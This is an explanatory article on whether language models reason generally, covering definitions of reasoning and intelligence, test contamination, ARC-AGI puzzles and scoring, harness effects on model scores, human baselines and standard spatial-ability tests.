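# Do language models have general reasoning? Spatial, mathematical and abstract tests compared with human intelligence

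## What general reasoning means and how it is tested

General reasoning is the ability to work out correct answers to unfamiliar problems across many domains. It differs from recalling an answer or applying a method that works only in familiar cases. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century. Computer scientists now ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have it too. They test for it with school exams, abstract puzzles, spatial tasks and, more recently, open problems in mathematics.

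Language models can solve very hard problems and still do badly on much easier ones, which people usually don't. By July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks, but it scored low on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that members of the public can work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it may remember and which tools it may use during a test. OpenAI's harness kept the model's earlier reasoning available as play went on and condensed long histories. With this harness, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

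So memory explained at least part of the low score. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute applies this distinction to AI in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A student who freezes in an exam has competence without performance, while one who has memorised the worked solution but is lost when the teacher alters the problem slightly has performance without competence. Both mismatches occur with language models, and much of the argument about them is over which one a given result reflects.

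### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, and its developers train it to predict the next word of a text. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, uses the fragment "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" as an example. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a training program adjusts the connections between units to make the word that actually came next, such as "deserved", more likely. To write, the model picks a word, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Further training on conversations, computer code and human ratings of answers turns the model into a chatbot.

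Each of those runs passes through a fixed number of layers, so the amount of computing it can do doesn't depend on the problem. This is an obstacle to reasoning, because the number of steps needed does vary with the problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search: take a step, use the result to choose the next, and stop once some condition holds.

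A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, gets round the limit. The model writes down a partial result, takes it back in as input and continues from there. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theorem that quantifies the gain. An idealised transformer (the standard design for language models) that may write *t*(*n*) words on an input of length *n* can simulate any computation that takes *t*(*n*) steps on a Turing machine, the textbook abstraction of a computer. The theorem describes what such a network could do with the right settings, but it doesn't establish whether training finds them.

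A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. Rewards are easiest to assign where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, a point sceptics emphasise.

Multimodal models take images as well as text. In a common design, an encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which is also the form in which the model receives words. The model then processes patches and words together. If the encoder loses a detail, such as where one line crosses another, the model may fail a visual puzzle before any reasoning starts.

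### Four routes to the same answer

The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is 5,050, and there are at least four ways to find it. One person might remember the answer because the question is famous. Another might put 100 into a memorised formula, *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A third might add the numbers up, a procedure that works for any list of numbers. Someone who has never met the problem might devise a method after noticing that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, so that there are fifty pairs of 101.

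All four get full marks. Asking for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99 instead would tell them apart. The remembered answer no longer applies, and the formula gives a wrong result if it is used unchanged. Plain addition still gives the right answer, 2,500, and so does pairing, because the numbers form twenty-five pairs that each add up to 100. General reasoning covers these last two routes, the general procedure and the new method, provided that they can be used in many domains and not just in arithmetic.

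Nwadike and colleagues make similar distinctions under different names. They call near-exact reproduction of seen text "memorization". Their example is a test question asking for the name of a logical fallacy, which nobody could derive without having met the term. They call answering through learned associations "comprehension". For example, when asked where Sammy would go to be where the people are, a model only needs to connect "people" with "populated areas". They reserve "reasoning" for the adaptive search described above. Their definition does not include novelty, so a model that has practised one kind of search ten thousand times and executes it flawlessly might be reasoning in their sense while having very little *general* reasoning.

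Practice of that sort is one form of contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. In the worst case, the training data includes the test items themselves, and the test measures memory. In a milder case, which is harder to detect, it includes only similar problems. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model trained on three school-style word problems with one trained on 10,000. The first model may have to work out the next problem, while the second may only have to complete a pattern, even though the problem is new to both. As an example of contamination, Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that OpenAI's older model GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

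### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Psychologists have long made a related distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the store of acquired knowledge and skill. A vocabulary test draws mainly on crystallised intelligence, while a puzzle made of unfamiliar shapes draws mainly on fluid intelligence. The distinction matters more for language models than for people, because models have learned from so much text that they can use this knowledge in place of problem-solving, even on tests whose designers never expected it. As Mitchell points out, tests for humans are designed on the assumption that the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet.

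François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, built a definition of intelligence around this difficulty in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how much the tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a system can acquire it with enough practice.

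Suppose Ana and Ben learn a board game unlike any they have played. Both end up beating the same opponent six times out of ten, but Ana needed 20 practice games and Ben needed 500. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure Ana showed more intelligence at this task. If we then learned that she had spent years playing a very similar game, those years would also count as relevant experience, and the comparison would have to be redone.

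ARC-AGI-3 applies this idea by counting the actions a player needs to complete each level, according to *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Only first attempts count, so that the score reflects learning and not rehearsal. A model's score is then compared with a human baseline, which depends on who took the test and how the testers combined the results. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This leaves out people who gave up, so beating the baseline is somewhat harder than beating the typical person who played.

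In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. This suggests human-level learning efficiency, which the measure was designed to detect, but the count covers only experience inside the game. Chollet's definition also includes the learner's prior knowledge and experience, which nobody knows how to measure for a language model. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she does not know how to talk about a system carrying its skill over to a new field "when something's been trained on everything". The ARC-AGI designers try to limit the problem by using new games that need only very basic prior knowledge. Stored answers are useless in these games, but how much related practice a model has had remains unknown.

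### Three positions on current models

Some researchers hold that models already reason generally. The best-known recent statement of this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in the journal *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent, once one makes fair comparisons and drops biases in favour of the human way of doing things. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its conversation, and argue from the breadth of the best systems' abilities, which include many of the clever things people do and are not confined to one type of task. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went nearly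 as far when he said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history, since OpenAI did not announce that it had measured AGI and that Astra had passed.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that the comment's argument shifts from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The objection has some force, because there is much better evidence that language models can do many kinds of task than for the stronger claim that they match people across all of them.

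The opposing view is that models mostly retrieve and recombine what they have absorbed. In 2024, before most of the results that now need explaining, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably the most prominent sceptic, has since narrowed his criticism. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games, something he had long said AI would need, and says the key unknown is how robust that ability is. The mathematician Levent Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus stressed the months of expert human guidance and the role of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs,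 and of its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubts that the success will carry over to medicine and business, which have nothing comparable to Lean and its library.

The argument has largely shifted from the claim that models only retrieve to the claim that their reasoning is strong where a machine can check the answer and unproven elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 poses a problem for the part of this argument that rests on Lean, because its games come with no library of formal knowledge. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize emphasises, so results on them don't show whether models can reason about messier problems.

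Marcus has thus moved fairly close to the view, held by Mitchell among others, that reasoning is a matter of degree and varies by domain. Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for abilities that are excellent on one problem and poor on a similar one, whereas in people, skill at one problem often predicts skill at similar ones. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that language models do not yet have the kind of internal world models needed to deal with novelty, and that individual humans are not all that general either. The second remark supports Chen and colleagues more than the sceptics, because unevenness alone cannot disqualify a machine if people are uneven too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman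 in some domains and subhuman in others. If they are right, there is no single answer to how close AI is to human intelligence.

Chollet also belongs here, though his statements have shifted with the evidence. In January 2025, as Simon Willison (2025) recorded, he said that passing the first ARC-AGI test showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but rather little about how close a system was to humans. Later that year, in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which models learn to predict the next word, had "plateaued on true generalization". That left room for gains from other kinds of training. He was among the reviewers of ARC Prize's post on Astra, which describes the model as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call it AGI.

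The mathematician Timothy Gowers argues in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that models are better at some parts of mathematics than others. He wrote in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He found the solutions extraordinarily impressive, but reasoned that if models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would already have produced far more results. He expected his description to become outdated quickly, and it has. OpenAI released another broad batch of results in October, and the Riemann proof followed in November. His argument is now weaker, although Alpöge's months of guidance suggest that people still had something to contribute.

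### What each kind of evidence can show

A score on a fixed test shows that a system gets those answers right under those conditions, but not how it does so. Mitchell's favourite cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was reading the questioner's face. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a similar case in AI, in which a system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams could also answer them with the diagrams removed, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

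Comparing models with people puts the models' scores in context and shows that someone without specialist training can do the task. But the comparison depends on how the human baseline was set, and the harness can affect a model's score as much as the model itself does. Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's memory features. Equal scores also don't show that a model and a person solved the task in the same way.

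Testing models on altered problems reveals more about how they reach their answers. Mitchell cites work by Apple researchers who added irrelevant remarks to school word problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. The drop is good evidence that those models, which are now old, got their original scores partly by relying on familiar patterns. A model that does as well on the altered problems has passed a harder test, though how much harder depends on how far they differ from anything in its training.

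An unsolved problem has no known answer to remember, so a new theorem is the cleanest evidence against pure recall. However, the theorem alone doesn't show how much blind trial and error went into finding it. Mitchell recalls a program from decades ago, which she remembers as EURISKO, that generated hundreds of combinations of ideas and relied on a human to pick out the few interesting ones. Today's systems work at a vastly larger scale, and it would be useful to know how many wrong paths they took and how they recognised the right one. After OpenAI's October results, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He concluded that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might have no generality at all.

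The remaining option is to examine the solution itself, as Nwadike and colleagues propose. They would have evaluators judge a chain of thought on validity, meaning whether its steps are sound, and faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. One does not guarantee the other. Lean can confirm every line of a proof without showing how the model found it, and a tidy explanation may have had little to do with the answer it accompanies. Evaluators also can't always read the model's reasoning. In the harness where Astra reached 99.9%, the reasoning carried over from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize could not read.

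## New abstract puzzles given to people and models

The ARC-AGI tests give people and models puzzles they have not seen before. Chollet published the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The leading models' scores on all three tests have risen from almost zero to almost full marks.

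### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also describes the two earlier ARC-AGI tests.

In a made-up example, the first pair starts with a black five-by-five grid with a blue square outline, three cells wide, in the middle. In the "after" grid, the single cell inside the outline is red. Several rules fit this pair: colour the centre of the grid, colour the middle of every blue shape, or fill any space that a blue line encloses. The second pair has two blue outlines, both away from the centre. One is complete and the other has a gap in its side, and only the complete one turns red inside. Of these rules, only the last fits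 both pairs. The test grid contains a blue U and a complete outline of four cells by five. The correct answer colours the six cells inside the outline red and leaves the U unfilled.

This puzzle requires no schooling, only the notion of inside and outside. ARC-AGI tasks rely on basic ideas about objects, geometry and physics, which psychologists call core knowledge. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to another task doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2 tasks have the same format but take more steps to solve, such as applying several rules in order or working out what a symbol stands for. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 on an average ARC-AGI-2 task. A solver can produce the correct grid without finding the intended rule, and researchers have studied this with a related set of puzzles called ConceptARC.

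### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and plan how to reach that goal.

In cd82, one of the public games, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The top left of the screen shows a target pattern. The player has to discover that the container's direction determines which side gets painted, then turn and dip it until the result matches the target. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 completed all six levels. It is also the game that GPT-5.6 Sol completed once OpenAI's harness let it keep its reasoning.

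Each game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

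Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing company models over the internet and another 55 for its annual competition. These hidden games are harder than the public ones for both people and AI, and the designers made them different so that practice on the public games would help only a little.

### Scoring by number of actions

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 simply count correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 also takes into account how many actions the player needed, under rules that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out. The human baseline for a level is, more exactly, the upper median of those who completed it, which means the person in third place if four or five people did. A model's score for the level is then

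(human baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 100%, one that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 4%. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that beats the baseline can get up to 115%, which can make up for a slower level in the same game. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower the score.

Each level is weighted by its number, so level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A model completes the first four levels in 20 actions each, needs 40 for level 5 and fails level 6. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points for the first four levels and 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 for the fifth, for a total of 11.25 out of 21, or about 54%. A model that completed all six levels but took 40 actions on each would score only 25%, so finishing a game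 can earn less than playing most of it efficiently.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Any level completed within this limit earns at least 4%, so a model that completed every level would score at least 4% overall. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%, which means they failed to complete most levels rather than completing them slowly.

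### Scores since 2020

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, so at least the format was not new to the model.

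Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in the paper introducing the test that o3 scored 3%. By July 2026, the best models scored above 90%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced a record of 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. The table shows selected scores, most of them from ARC Prize's *Results*.

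| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
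| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |

Only a small group of leading models get near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. Many cheaper or open-weight models (ones anyone can download) still score in single digits, even when they do well on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap in July, scoring 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The squared penalty lowers ARC-AGI-3 percentages, but it can't explain a gap that large.

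Part of the explanation may be that ARC-AGI-2 was no longer very new to the models. Models receive ARC tasks as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colour code nor ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It also describes how a company could go much further by having a model invent new tasks, solve them and check the solutions. The company then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process until the model has practised on millions of similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both grid tests, intentionally or not.

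This is the milder form of contamination, since the hidden tasks stayed hidden, but it makes a score above 90% weaker evidence of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition. It is hard to believe that a model so small by current standards has more general reasoning than o3, which scored 3%, so narrow training can evidently raise scores on this test considerably.

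### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

Before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined what was going wrong in 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. The team wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand.

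Most often, a model identified what an action did but failed to work out how the game as a whole worked. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container and then dip it to reproduce the target.

The models also kept mistaking new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a wall of bricks, and wasted moves testing that idea. Models could also win a level without understanding it. In a game called ka59, Opus completed level 1 in 37 actions even though it wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

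The two models scored similarly but had rather different weaknesses. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea without committing to it. In ar25, a game built on reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

OpenAI's researchers saw similar confusion when they watched GPT-5.6 Sol play in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also struggle to carry lessons from one level to the next. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Forgetting explains less convincingly why a model would think it was playing Breakout,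 so some of the failures in ARC Prize's analysis were probably failures of reasoning.

### What a model may remember

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and in it a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer has built. For GPT-6 Astra, these are the same two features that helped Sol.

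Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, and its 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness cost about $19,000. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best Standard result. The article also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had printed between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain for two months.

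The gap persists in newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra's score falls from 100% to 70.3% in the Standard harness. Faisal lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader in that harness, with 81.2%.

The Provider Adapter harness seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking without having to write it down. Chollet accepts settings of this kind. Replying to OpenAI in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He rejected harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The case for the Standard harness is that it treats all models alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. That is reasonable to expect of an AGI, but the human testers did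 not have to work under the same restriction.

Neither harness exactly reproduces the conditions people played under, because people saw a picture and the models received each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on these games. The foundation's paper argues that perception is not the bottleneck, because a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game without changing what the model was shown. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on the record of play, which could have helped it pick out objects as well as plan.

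Chollet wants to exclude purpose-built harnesses like Duke's. They looked brittle in early tests, where the harness that worked so well on that game left Opus 4.6 at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded in March that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games, but that conclusion has not held up well. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way, though only on the public games, which harness designers can study in advance.

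The competition is a stricter test because its games are hidden. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tests ideas about a game in short bursts of actions and records confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. So a fairly cheap model can do well on games it has never seen if someone gives it a good method for investigating them. Other cheap models may therefore have scored in the single digits more because they failed to come up with such a method than because they couldn't follow one. Extra training also contributed to the system's score, and no one coached the human testers in how to explore, so its score can't be fairly compared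 with theirs.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to complete the games, since a model might complete them only by trying far more actions. Programs that search by brute force still do need far more actions, but the best language models now tend either not to understand a game at all or to play it about as efficiently as people.

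Comparing the number of actions favors Astra a little, because testers earned $5 for each game they completed in a 90-minute session, which encouraged them to play quickly but not to save moves. Neither the testers nor Astra were told how they would be scored, but Astra could think at length before each move without any penalty. Astra compares less well on cost. It cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

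Astra's notes are the most direct evidence of how it played. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes list, in order, the changes to make to particular parts of a mechanism, or match each operation to the position of its button. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise or as dense.

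In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program to find its way, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is very close to what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do, which was to turn the individual effects they saw into a working model of the game. The notes make it hard to argue that Astra was only matching surface patterns.

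### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. A game can therefore count as solvable even if most people who tried it failed.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. At a centre in San Francisco, testers of varied ages, jobs and education made 342 attempts and completed the game in 145 of them, or about 42%. Completion rates varied a lot between games, from all ten people who tried r11l to only two of the fourteen who tried bp35. The game lp85 accounts for 54 of the attempts but only 15 of the successes, and without it the overall completion rate is 45%.

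The completion rate understates how well people played, because many who failed to finish a game got most of the way through it. In bp35, which has nine levels, two people finished every level and four more finished eight. OpenAI estimated from recordings of play that the average tester would score 48% under the ARC-AGI-3 scoring rules. This is probably the best single figure to compare with a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning retained, scored 38.3%, somewhat below the average tester. Astra scored clearly above the average tester. Even in the Standard harness it reached 62.7%, and that was on the hidden games, which are harder.

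The choice of games also favoured people. The designers tested 414 candidates and revised or dropped those that fewer than two people could complete. This suits a test meant to find what people can do and AI can't, but a game that only two of fourteen people complete isn't easy for humans in the ordinary sense.

Some critics concluded that the contrast between humans and models was an artefact. On the forum LessWrong, *momom2's shortform* called the headline of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure that guaranteed the result. The criticism of the human figure is fair, because a baseline drawn only from people who succeeded gives "humans" 100% by definition, but it doesn't explain the models' low scores. Under the same harsh rules, the average person would have scored about 48% on the public games, while the models of March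 2026 scored below 1% on the hidden ones and left most levels unfinished. ARC Prize has since made the rules milder by changing the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, because a single lucky run could distort the result. Together with the higher cap on level scores, this added only about half a percentage point.

The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard also gives a human score of 100%, which again means only that at least two people solved each task. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates a more useful number from the test's technical paper. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of the 120 semi-private tasks solved it, so the average participant solved about 53% or fewer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was already about level with that participant, scoring 52.9% at a cost of $1.90 a task. The leaderboard's 98% human score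 on ARC-AGI-1 comes from one person who attempted 100 tasks. People recruited online averaged 64% when independent researchers gave them the easier public evaluation tasks.

The post suggests several reasons why people did so poorly on ARC-AGI-2. Participants received $5 for each solution and had a fixed amount of time, so skipping a hard task could pay better than persisting. ARC Prize noticed a few ARC-AGI-3 testers doing the same and excluded their sessions. Some tasks may also have more than one sensible answer, in which case even an ideal solver would sometimes miss the intended one. Partly for this reason, the post predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8%, so either few tasks are truly ambiguous or the model has learned enough about ARC puzzles to guess which answers their designers prefer.

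People did about equally well on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved far more of ARC-AGI-2 than the average participant did, but it did worse than the average tester on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, even with its memory restored. Its strengths on static grids didn't transfer to games, as one would expect if much of its skill came from practice with grids.

### Full marks and general intelligence

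A test is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. ARC-AGI-2 is saturated, and so is ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, which ARC Prize describes in its paper as "definitionally a moving target". Once models pass one test, the designers look for something else that people can do and models can't.

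One reply is that the standard for general intelligence was changed after a model met it. When ARC Prize published its human results, it wrote that AGI would be here "when a system can learn like a human", and that its dataset was "the receipt" for the claim that we don't have it yet. The paper defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on games that a system sees for the first time, which Astra has done. If the earlier failures counted as evidence that models lacked general intelligence, success should count as evidence that they have more of it.

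The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* summarises Chollet's argument at the launch that a true AGI would eventually solve these games because ordinary people can. By this argument, an AGI must be able to pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that a model is an AGI. Read this way, ARC Prize has been consistent, although talk of a "receipt" encouraged people to think a pass would prove more.

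How much a pass should count depends on how new the games were to the model. ARC Prize can keep purpose-built harnesses off its official leaderboard, but it can't see what a company has trained a model on. The 25 public games had been available for more than five months when OpenAI released Astra, long enough to produce many imitations to train on. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, which limits how much such training could have helped, but the history of ARC-AGI-2 suggests that it may still have helped.

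ARC Prize sees signs of abilities broader than skill at games. According to Faisal, it said when presenting the results of its 2026 competition that recent AI proofs in mathematics, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will include tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

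## Standard spatial tests given to people and models

Psychologists measured spatial ability long before language models existed, so a lot is known about how people handle spatial tasks. Researchers have now given versions of these tasks to models. In each of five studies from 2025 and 2026, people outscored the best model tested, usually by a wide margin. None of the studies included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, so the gaps they found are for earlier models.

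### Four kinds of spatial ability

Visualisation is the ability to transform a shape in the mind, often in several steps. Paper folding is a typical test. Suppose someone folds a square sheet in half, left edge onto right, then in half again, top edge onto bottom, and punches a hole near the bottom right corner. The unfolded sheet has four holes, one near each corner. A hole punched near the top left corner of the folded sheet would instead produce four holes around the centre.

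Mental rotation is judging how an object would look from another angle without turning it. A simple example is picking which of the letters d, p and q is a rotated b. The answer is q, because d and p are mirror images of b. Standard tests use figures built from cubes, which test-takers must imagine turning in three dimensions. In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that people took longer to match two such figures when the angle between them was larger, as if they were turning one of the figures at a steady speed.

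Perspective taking means working out how a scene would look from another position. For example, a picture might show a bat with a book directly below it and an apple to the right of the bat. Someone standing at the bat and facing the book would have the apple on their left.

Navigation is finding the way through a space too large to see all at once. Suppose a guide leads a visitor two blocks north, one block east and two blocks south. If the visitor has kept track, they know the starting point is one block west and can walk straight there along a street they have never used.

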